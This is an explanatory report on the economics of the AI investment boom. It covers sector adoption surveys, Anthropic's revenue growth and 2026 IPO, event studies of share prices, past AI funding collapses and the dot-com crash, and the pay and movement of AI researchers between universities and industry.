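Anthropic can directly observe how people use Claude. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) samples conversations on Claude.ai, which mostly come from consumers, and requests that reach Claude through other software, which mostly come from businesses. It then asks Claude questions about the anonymized transcripts, such as whether the user was working, studying or doing something personal. This avoids relying on people's memories or a manager's guess about what employees do. But the index covers only one company's users, and a count of conversations doesn't show how many businesses use AI or what they paid.

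### Which sectors use AI and which pay

The sectors that use AI most work mainly with text, numbers and code. In the spring of 2026, 39.7% of American businesses in the information sector, which includes software companies, used AI. The share was 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The ranking is similar in Europe. In Eurostat figures reported in IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies*, the information and communication sector led with 49%, followed by professional and scientific services with over 30%. Every other sector was below 16%.

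In software, it is fairly clear how a working product leads to new investment. Programmers' demand for Claude Code drove much of Anthropic's revenue growth, and a shortage of compute in the third quarter of 2026 led the company to buy more at short notice. Better programming models can also speed up Anthropic's own research, which gives it another reason to invest in them. But the extra compute could serve any customer, so the purchase does not prove that money from programmers paid for better programming models.

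Revenue from AI adoption is much harder to trace in finance. Finance workers have quickly adopted chatbots, which can analyze documents and draft reports. Allen reports that 63% of them used generative AI for work in late 2025, the highest share among the five large industries compared. Under the Census Bureau's old question, the share of financial businesses using AI more than doubled in the year to September 2025, while growth slowed in most of the other industries. But these surveys count a bank as a user whether it buys ten subscriptions or ten thousand, so they don't measure the revenue from that adoption.

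It is even harder to tell whether banks' payments then led to more spending on models for banking. A lab can sell the same general model to a bank, a hospital and a software company, and it does not have to spend each customer's money on research for that customer's sector. A bank's subscription may pay for a better programming model. The reinvestment loop is therefore difficult to test one sector at a time, and a sector can benefit from investment it did little to finance.

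In the two weeks to October 4, 27.6% of American health care businesses used AI, slightly more than the 24.6% of all American businesses. But nursing and residential care facilities use it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, according to Kent Applied. American statistics understate medical demand for AI in one respect, because they count pharmaceutical companies as manufacturing and life sciences research firms as professional services.

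Professional services also include lawyers, accountants, engineers and advertising agencies, and the published figures do not separate them. One third of these businesses used AI at the end of 2025, but the share of law firms could be much higher or lower. AI has contributed to science, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that it already seems to be speeding up research directly. This does not show that scientists pay much for AI, since a mathematical proof can impress investors without producing any revenue from mathematicians.

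The surveys provide little information about defense. They cover only businesses, so they leave out purchases by defense ministries, and they count arms makers that use AI simply as manufacturers. They have no separate category for robotics either. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* finds that agriculture, transportation and construction lag behind nationally in adopting AI. Robots might eventually do the most work in these sectors, so money going into robotics is more likely to reflect hopes about them than their current use of AI.

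### Many users, few large customers

Revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. The share of American businesses using AI grew by 42% between November 2025 and October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in AI use between December and early May in the information sector or in finance, the sectors it singles out for high use. Anthropic earned slightly more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

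Part of Anthropic's growth may have come from winning customers from rivals, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still, a 42% increase in users cannot explain a 13-fold increase in revenue. The survey therefore suggests heavier use by existing customers, as do Anthropic's own accounts.

Businesses could use AI much more heavily than they do. In Bonney and colleagues' data, 57% of the businesses that use AI do so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

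AI use can be widespread among small businesses and still produce little revenue. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had completed its small-business training program, and 86% used AI. But only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These owners are probably more interested in new tools than most. Even so, The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 73% of the users paid nothing or less than $100 a month.

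A million businesses each paying $100 a month would bring in $1.2 billion a year, about 1.5% of Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. The roughly 250 customers who each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic brought in at least twice that. Investors judging whether AI will earn back its costs therefore learn more from these customers' spending than from the number of businesses that have tried a chatbot. Allen raises the possibility that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could justify the investment without much revenue from other sectors.

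AI use can also spread without bringing the frontier labs any revenue. Developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, publish their trained models for anyone to download and run. Surveys count a company that runs one of these models as an AI user, even though it pays nothing to OpenAI or Anthropic for it. The company may still pay a cloud provider for computing time, which encourages investment in data centers.

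Open-source models so far seem to be a small part of the American market. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open-source models. Fewer than 6% of businesses in Ramp's data used platforms associated with such models, up modestly since the start of the year.

Open models are gaining much faster on OpenRouter and Vercel, services that let customers switch easily among models. Customers of these services tend to be sophisticated and use a lot of AI, so Carollo and colleagues think they may be an early sign of what others will do. The 6% figures understate how much this matters to the labs, since a few heavy users can be worth more than a million small ones. If heavy users switch to open models for routine work, AI could spread further while the labs' revenue grows more slowly.

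### Which came first

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) dates the start of the American data center boom to mid-2024, when spending on computers, communications equipment and data centers rose above its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP.

By November 2024, about 31% of American workers used generative AI for work. But Allen's figures for growth under the Census Bureau's old question imply that fewer than 6% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2024. The labs' revenue that year was also tiny compared with the technology companies' capital expenditure. Investors could therefore see many users when they began to spend heavily, but they had to guess how many would pay.

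Others who have studied the boom also conclude that expectations played a large part. Brainard (2025) said in a December presentation that AI was still at an early stage of spreading through the economy, but its promise was already changing where capital went. Carollo and colleagues attribute data center investment to both current and expected demand. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending, and work backward from that spending to calculate how large a productivity boom would justify it. Their approach assumes that the companies spend only what they expect to earn back, but fear of losing to a rival could lead them to spend more.

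Businesses' plans now predict AI adoption more accurately. TechInformed describes a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared the share of businesses that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. In the third quarter of 2023, their plans implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% did. Investors can now predict with some confidence how many businesses will use AI half a year ahead, but this is of limited use to someone planning a data center that will operate for many years.

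Since 2024, adoption and investment have risen together, but that does not prove adoption caused the investment. Better models could have caused both, by making AI more useful to businesses and more promising to investors. Investment could also have increased adoption, because it pays for the chips that wider use requires. Enthusiasm can also spread among executives and investors at the same time, so that companies adopt AI partly to avoid looking old-fashioned.

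Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem. When a Danish company pays Anthropic, it helps finance data centers in the United States, so high use in Denmark need not lead to more investment there. A better test would use a change in one sector's demand that was unrelated to the quality of the models. If a new privacy rule kept hospitals from using AI, for example, economists could check whether labs and their investors cut spending on medical products but kept investing in products for banks. Even this test would miss some of the effect, because labs develop general models for many sectors at once.

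### Why returns take time

A company can buy an AI subscription in minutes but may need years to change how it works. Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors because their machines were arranged around a large central engine that drove them with belts, as Rinehart (2026) recalled in testimony to the U.S. Senate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity but warn that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

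Legal uncertainty and poor data are common obstacles too. Among German companies that had considered AI but did not use it, 65% cited a lack of knowledge, 61% privacy concerns and 60% unclear legal consequences, according to Destatis. Another 47% said AI was incompatible with their existing equipment and software, and 41% reported problems with the availability or quality of their data. Only 36% said it cost too much, so cheaper models alone would not win over many of these companies. But in an EU survey of small and medium-sized businesses, half named high investment costs as a barrier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*. The cost of adopting AI includes training and new software as well as the subscription.

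Companies outside the technology sector are not yet investing heavily in the kinds of lasting assets that accompanied earlier technologies. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow", with most companies buying subscriptions and adding little capital of their own. Furman's figures are consistent with this, showing that US private investment excluding data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. AI may require fewer new buildings and machines than electricity did. Or most companies may have hardly begun to reorganize, in which case much of the demand investors are counting on is still years away.

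Some costs of AI investment have arrived before the benefits. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that this investment has driven up the price of memory chips, which is now making consumer electronics more expensive. People who don't use AI can therefore face higher prices too.

### Measured gains and the case for doubt

In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times quoted Torsten Slok as saying that American companies outside the technology sector had seen no financial payoff from AI. His claim is a serious warning for the labs, because companies will not keep increasing their spending on AI forever unless they gain from it. The newspaper also reported that some corporate customers were cutting back as prices rose. At Anthropic, spending by other customers more than offset any such cuts, since sales were still growing rapidly.

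Slok's claim is about profits, but a technology can be useful without making its users more profitable. If every supermarket used AI to cut costs, competition might force them to pass the savings on to shoppers. Their profits would then not rise, but they couldn't easily stop paying for AI. The labs could make money from them, at least until they found a cheaper supplier.

Slok's firm, Apollo, has been too pessimistic before. In September 2025 it published a chart based on Census data that seemed to show AI use declining at large companies. Willison found that, under the new wording, use by companies with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The increase shows that companies weren't giving up on AI, though it doesn't refute Slok's point about profits.

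Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Furman's often-cited estimate that the data center boom has raised American GDP by 0.3% includes the effect of spending on construction and equipment but not any benefit from using AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University offers the most optimistic reading of the national figures. American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. Brynjolfsson argues that companies have finished much of the costly work of adapting to AI and are starting to benefit. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on AI infrastructure could explain much of the economic growth, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. A stronger objection, from Carollo and colleagues, is that productivity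 growth began to pick up before generative AI was widely used.

More detailed data provide better evidence of gains. Highfill and Samuels (2026) compare American industries in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* and find in their main model that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs needed for production. They estimate this indirectly because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Bonney and colleagues find that businesses that use AI more extensively also perform better commercially, but AI may not be the cause, since successful businesses can afford more experiments.

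Colajanni (2026) tries to reduce this problem in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for the European chambers of commerce, by removing lasting differences, such as one country always being more productive than another. The link between AI and productivity remains positive, but the method cannot rule out that other changes at the same time, such as new management or other new software, explain it. The link is strongest for image recognition and the automation of business processes. Companies used image recognition long before chatbots existed, and they don't need a frontier lab to supply it, so some of the best-documented gains from AI may do little to finance AGI research.

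Many customers seem to be buying AI for what they expect it to do later. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted, on average, that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, although nine in ten had seen no effect so far. The predicted gain is just under half a percentage point a year, about a third of the acceleration that Brynjolfsson sees in the American figures for 2025.

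## Share prices and past booms

Investors, like many of AI's customers, may be paying for what they expect the technology to do later. Share prices help to show these expectations because they move as soon as enough investors change their minds. But a high share price does not fund research by itself, since in most trades one investor pays another and the company gets nothing. The company benefits only when it sells new shares, borrows money or pays its staff in equity.

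### How event studies work

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. It compares the share's return with the return investors could have expected without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it normally moves with the market. Economists estimate both from earlier months. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises 1% on the day of an announcement and the share rises 3%, the expected return is 1.2% and the abnormal return is the remaining 1.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

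The method picks up only surprises. If investors already expected an excellent new AI model, its release may not move prices, and if they expected an even better one, prices may fall. Other news in the same few days can also distort the result, and the risk is greater over longer periods.

### Who gained from ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 suits this method because few investors expected it. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) used the method in *Generative AI and Firm Values* to test whether investors favored companies whose employees do work that AI could help with or take over. They had a GPT model sort 19,265 work tasks. It rated 14% as directly exposed to ChatGPT and another 22% as exposed if someone built suitable software. Tasks in the second group counted half as much as those in the first.

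They used these ratings to calculate the exposure of each occupation, and then of 2,518 listed American companies. If half of a company's employees have jobs with 60% exposure and half have jobs with 10%, the company's exposure is 35%, the average in the sample. IBM and Intuit ranked high, and Starbucks and Walmart ranked low.

Over the next two weeks, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed fifth by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in total. The gap was about as large when Eisfeldt and colleagues left out technology companies, and it had not closed by March 2023. In the first version of the study, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that finance and transportation companies lost value overall.

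In line with the share price moves, exposed companies later became more profitable and advertised fewer of the jobs that AI could affect. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of “Generative AI and Firm Values”*, points out that analysts raised their forecasts of these companies' earnings but not of their sales. Investors therefore seem to have expected savings on wages, which are also the starting point of the investor's calculation for an AGI company. But these savings belonged to the companies using AI. If those customers keep most of the benefit, their shares can rise while the labs earn little.

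The study covers one event, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates on the last day of the two weeks, which could have affected office-based companies and restaurants differently. It also compares companies with each other, so it can't show whether ChatGPT raised the value of the stock market as a whole.

### Model releases and AI announcements

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, link share prices to spending on AI. They used OpenRouter records covering 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from January 2024 to April 2026. Shares that tended to rise when AI use grew faster later returned 0.6% a week more than shares that tended to fall, a difference that would compound to about 37% a year.

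In the five days around a frontier lab's model release, the gap was 1.7%, or 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The adjusted figure is only weakly significant. More than half of the weekly gap remained when Borri and colleagues left out the release weeks.

The gap was 0.52% a week when AI use was measured by closed frontier models, more than twice the 0.23% when it was measured by open-weight models. It remained after adjusting for how often people searched for AI on Google. Investors therefore seem to distinguish heavy, paid use from general excitement. However, OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, its customers are unusually sophisticated, and the whole study period was a boom.

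Bond prices are harder to interpret than share prices. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that rates should also rise, for the same reason, if investors expected AI to kill everyone. But Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) found that long-term US rates fell around the time of 30 major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mostly after releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation. Investors apparently think these releases matter for the whole economy, but not in the way the simplest theory predicts.

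Investors have been less enthusiastic about companies that merely announce AI projects. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, by Keil, Martin and Schiereck, examined 526 such announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, so a company worth €10 billion would be worth about €18 million less than expected.

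Skepticism about such announcements is reasonable, because many companies that talk about AI barely use it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) relies on annual reports, in which false statements are illegal, to separate real use from hype. In 2025, 11% of these large American companies had built AI deeply into their business, and another 10% used it to produce goods or services. Technology companies that used more AI had higher market values relative to their assets, but there was no such link in other sectors.

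### New names and false claims

Investors have been much less careful with small companies. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names, usually ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares returned 74% more than expected. Companies with little or no internet business gained about as much as the others, and the gains did not fade during the study. In *The Game of the Name*, Rau and other economists found that companies that removed ".com" from their names after the crash gained about 70% over 60 days.

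Some companies' shares have recently jumped after they associated themselves with AI. In April 2026 the struggling shoe company Allbirds said it would sell its shoe business for $39 million, rent out computing power and call itself NewBird AI. Brown's *A rose AI by any other name* (2026) reports that its shares went from just over $2 to more than $24, then fell back below $10 within weeks. Myseum's shares gained nearly 150% after it added "AI" to its name, according to Invezz's *US firms pivot to AI as markets reward hype but punish missteps* (2026). Brown also describes Algorhythm, a former karaoke company whose shares tripled when it announced AI software for trucking. Shares in three established logistics companies fell by 15% to 25% on the same news. Algorhythm's share price later collapsed.

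Such cases show that some investors will buy shares on very little information. NewBird AI also planned to raise $50 million, so such enthusiasm can give a company money to spend. But journalists pick these examples because they are extreme, so they don't show what usually happens when a company adds "AI" to its name.

Some companies have gone further and lied about their use of AI. Exaggerating that use is known as "AI washing", and *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the think tank CFG, finds it widespread alongside genuine breakthroughs. In March 2024 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed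 customers' purchases, but the prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

These cases concern claims about what a product does today, which investigators can check. A prediction that AGI will arrive in a few years is much harder to prove false, and even if it is wrong, the person who made it may have sincerely believed it.

### Expectations that help to fulfill themselves

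Since the 1990s sociologists, notably Harro van Lente, have studied how promises about a technology can help bring it about. Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable. If enough people believe this, funders set money aside, researchers move into the field and companies fear being left out. The promise then becomes a target that people feel obliged to meet. Their work makes success more likely, and each success makes the next promise easier to believe.

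Computer chips are the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace. Chipmakers and their suppliers began to plan their products around this prediction because each expected to lose to competitors if it fell behind. The prediction stayed roughly accurate for decades, partly because the whole industry was working to meet it.

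Something similar may have happened with AI. Investors who believed that larger models would be more capable paid for the compute to train them, and the models did become more capable. Belief alone could not have done this, because if scaling had not worked, more money would only have produced more expensive failures. Broken promises can also drive funders away from a field for years.

The journalist Brian Merchant argues in *AI Generated Business* (2024) that talk of AGI is mainly a way to raise money, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna attack the industry's promises more broadly in *The AI Con* (2025). The term is convenient for fundraising because AGI has no agreed test, so it is hard to show that a lab has failed to deliver it. The possible reward is also large enough for investors to excuse years of losses. Anthropic's leaked 2023 pitch, with its promise to automate large parts of the economy,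 is the kind of talk these critics have in mind.

A claim can help a company raise money and still be true, so it is fairer to judge the labs by whether their predictions have turned out to be exaggerated.

### How the forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and concludes that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

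Todd expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, found by AI agents.

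Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI by the end of the year may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Other reviews of past forecasts are less favorable to the optimists. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described an especially fast route to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among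 five well-known predictions whose deadlines had passed. One of the failures was Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Five predictions are a small sample, and the Ledger chose them because they attracted attention. It also counts a near miss as a failure. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. It did not, but Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, 18 months after the prediction.

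Todd's results make it hard to argue that the labs attracted money mainly by exaggerating what AI could soon do. They don't show that the investments will pay off, since a technology can advance faster than expected and still earn less than it cost. The sociologists would also expect these results, because the leaders whose forecasts came closest were spending billions of dollars to make them come true.

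### The cuts after the Lighthill report

AI researchers were once far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Early programs that proved theorems and played checkers made this seem plausible. Governments, especially the American military's research agency (now DARPA), gave university laboratories generous grants with few conditions, and young researchers joined a new field that seemed about to solve a great scientific problem.

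In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field. Lighthill found that no part of AI had achieved the major impact its researchers had promised. The main technical obstacle was that methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones. A program that considers ten options at each step has to examine 100,000 sequences for a five-step plan but 100 billion billion for a 20-step plan.

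British funding shrank until only a few universities still had substantial AI research. DARPA also cut its support in the mid-1970s, after Congress pressed it to focus on work with a clear military use. AI had almost no paying customers then, so a few officials could end most of its funding.

The field's ideas survived, and some stubborn researchers stayed. Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh when Lighthill's review appeared, and he continued to work on neural networks.

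### The collapse of expert systems

Companies led the next boom, which was in expert systems. These programs apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the parts for customers' orders, and reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Other large companies set up AI departments. In 1982, Japan began a national project to build a new generation of intelligent computers, and the American and British governments, afraid of losing to Japan, started spending heavily again.

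XCON's savings were real, but they were hard to repeat in other work. Expert systems failed in situations their rules did not cover, and someone had to keep rewriting the rules as products and procedures changed. Many systems also ran on expensive specialized computers from companies such as Symbolics. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less, and the market for the specialized machines collapsed. DARPA cut its AI funding again at about the same time.

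Businesses kept the useful parts of expert systems. Banks and insurers still use if-then rules to process applications, though few people now call this AI. In 1985, Symbolics registered the first internet address ending in ".com".

### The dot-com crash

In the late 1990s, investors expected the internet to change how people shop, communicate and work. They funded hundreds of companies with few sales because they believed whoever attracted customers first would keep them. Stock options drew graduates and experienced managers to these companies. Telephone companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products.

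The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78% by October 2002. Interest rates had risen, and many startups ran out of cash before they had a workable business. Without new investment, these companies could no longer buy equipment or advertising, so their suppliers lost sales too. The share of new American college students planning to study computer science also fell by more than 60% between 2000 and 2004, according to the Computing Research Association.

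The investors were broadly right about the internet. The cables later carried cheap internet traffic, and Amazon survived a fall of more than 90% in its share price. But being right about the technology did not protect investors who had paid too much for shares. The network equipment maker Cisco was profitable and growing fast in March 2000, when investors valued it at about 28 times its yearly sales. Its shares then lost more than 85% of their value and did not regain their peak until December 2025.

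### Anthropic's shares and today's boom

Anthropic's share price has fluctuated widely since its November 2026 offering. The first-day prices come from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and the later ones from Fortune's December reports.

| Time | Share price | Approximate company value |
|---|---|---|
| Offering | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
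| End of first day | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| Within the first week | below $83 | below $1.5 trillion |
| December 4 | about $120 | $2.2 trillion |

Anthropic's value rose by roughly $670 billion from its low point in about ten days, although the company published no quarterly results in that time. Most of its value depends on profits many years away, so a small change in expected growth can justify a large change in price. A shift in investors' mood can also cause a large change, and the price alone does not show which of the two was responsible. In The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX said that some buyers may have feared missing a rare opportunity.

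None of that $670 billion went to Anthropic, which had already sold its 956 million new shares at $83. Selling them at the first day's closing price would have raised about $13.5 billion more. The 17% gain that day was also ordinary. New listings in 1999 and 2000 gained about 65% on average, according to the economist Jay Ritter, although very large offerings usually rise less than small ones.

Investors in AI were also more selective than those in 1999, when a new name was enough to raise a company's share price. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the Nasdaq fell 2.3% and the S&P 500 fell for the sixth day in a row, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports. Investors bought shares in a lab with fast-growing sales while selling much of the rest of the technology sector.

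Those sales are the clearest difference from 1973 and from most dot-com startups. Funding also comes from many more sources, so no single review could end it. And AI has recently advanced faster than most forecasters expected, whereas in 1973 and 1987 it had fallen far short of what its proponents had promised.

But Cisco's sales were growing fast too. At its December 4 price, Anthropic was worth about 27 times its annualized October revenue, close to Cisco's ratio at the peak. Anthropic is growing much faster than Cisco was, which could justify a higher ratio, but Cisco made large profits and Anthropic does not. Suppliers are again financing their customers, as Lucent did, and the technology giants are spending more than their businesses bring in. Cheap open-weight models could also take customers from the labs, as ordinary workstations did from Symbolics.

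A crash now might leave less behind than the dot-com crash did. Fiber-optic cable lasts for decades, but if AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, as Epoch assumes in its model of the economy, they would be worth 24% of their original price after four years. Buildings, power connections and published research would last longer, as would trained models if someone could still afford to run them.

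## Pay and employment records

Published research, trained models, and the skills of the people who made them would survive a crash in AI investment. According to news reports, labs pay extraordinary sums for those skills. Employment records show more reliably what AI researchers earn and where they work, but the best American records end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. For later years, the evidence comes from company filings, press reports, and claims by people who had something to gain from making the numbers sound large or small.

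### Following researchers from papers to payrolls

The economist Akcigit and colleagues compiled the most detailed record of AI researchers' careers in the United States. They matched authors in a large database of scientific papers to confidential Census Bureau data on each person's employer and quarterly earnings. The record covers 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Earlier studies mostly tracked researchers through their publications, so they could not follow people who stopped publishing after joining a company.

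A name on a paper rarely identifies one person, so the economists searched for people with that name within 50 miles of the institution listed on the paper, then checked whether any of them had worked there within two years of publication. They matched 63% of the paper-author pairs.

The study counts anyone who published most often in AI or a neighboring field, such as computer vision or data science, as an AI researcher. It defines "industry" as every employer except universities and colleges, which includes hospitals as well as Google. The results therefore describe AI researchers in general, and probably few of them were working on AGI.

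The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Universities also hired more AI researchers, going from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500. Industry's share of AI papers increased only from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents, already 86%, reached 95%.

The median age of researchers in industry also fell from 39 to 37, while the median in universities stayed at 42. The share born in the United States fell from 51% in the first decade to 45% in the second, mainly because more came from China and India. American companies therefore depend partly on visas for their talent. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026) that Anthropic listed immigration policy among the risks in its prospectus.

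### Pay at the top

The next table gives the yearly earnings, in 2015 dollars, needed to enter each group. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry, roughly 200 people, each earned more than $1.94 million in 2021.

| Group of AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,000 | $517,000 |
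| Universities, top 10% | $184,000 | $186,000 |

The pay gap between the top 1% of AI researchers in industry and the top 1% in universities grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, an increase of 400%. Among scientists in all fields, the gap grew by 75%, so a general rise in corporate science pay cannot explain most of the increase in AI.

Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation. Akcigit and colleagues think this mostly reflects a growing number of doctoral students and part-time lecturers, who earn less, rather than pay cuts for professors.

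Top pay in industry began to climb in the early 2010s, about when Hinton and two students showed what neural networks could do with images. The timing is consistent with companies suddenly having a use for these researchers. But the records count shares as earnings when employees gain full ownership of them, and technology shares rose sharply in the same decade. Some researchers may have earned more only because their employer's share price went up. The records also leave out unexercised stock options and any gains on shares that employees kept, so top incomes were higher than the records show.

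### Who left the universities

The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021. Most of the increase came from researchers under 40, whose rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. At 6.6% a year, about half of a group would leave within ten years. About 70% of those who left remained in industry over the next five years.

After 2017, more of the young researchers who left went to large, old companies, which Akcigit and colleagues define as having at least 1,000 employees and being at least 20 years old. The yearly rate of moves to these companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. The economists connect this change to the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers improve with more data and compute, and large technology companies had plenty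 of both.

The age limit makes this result a little less clear. Google started in 1998, so it can have counted as old only from about 2018. Facebook started in 2004 and would still have counted as young in 2021. Some of the shift to "old" companies may therefore be due to Google passing the age limit. This is unlikely to explain the whole shift, because moves to younger companies would then have fallen, and they did not.

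Researchers can also work for a company without giving up their university post. The share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% before 2017 to 11.5% afterward. The true share is higher, because the records do not include consulting contracts.

### Comparing people who changed jobs

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities. Comparing the industry movers with people who stayed put would be misleading, since anyone who changes jobs is likely to get a raise. They measured how much each group's earnings and output changed. If pay rose 80% for industry movers and 10% for university movers, for example, the relative gain would be 1.8 divided by 1.1, minus 1, or 64%.

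The actual gain was close to that. Three years after the move, the researchers who had joined industry had gained 63% in earnings relative to the others. For scientists in all fields, the equivalent gain was 23%.

| Outcome | Relative change after three years | Yearly average before the move | Yearly average implied after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | −65% | 2.09 | about 0.7 |
| Patents | +530% | 0.06 | about 0.4 |

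A typical researcher who moved to a company went from one patent every 17 years to one every two or three. The relative increase is large because the starting rate was so low. The drop in papers was larger in absolute terms, at more than one a year. The drop doesn't prove that these people did less research, because companies keep many results secret.

The 63% relative gain started from a low base. Before moving, the researchers who later joined industry earned about 37% less than those who later changed universities. After moving, they earned about 3% more. Many were probably doctoral students or junior researchers who had not yet reached a normal salary. The records also omit some student stipends, which makes earnings before the move look too low and the gain too large.

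Researchers were also not assigned to industry at random. The economists found no sign that the two groups' earnings or output were diverging before the move, which is reassuring. But a researcher who has lost interest in writing papers may join a company for that reason, and would have published less even without moving.

### What companies have disclosed since 2021

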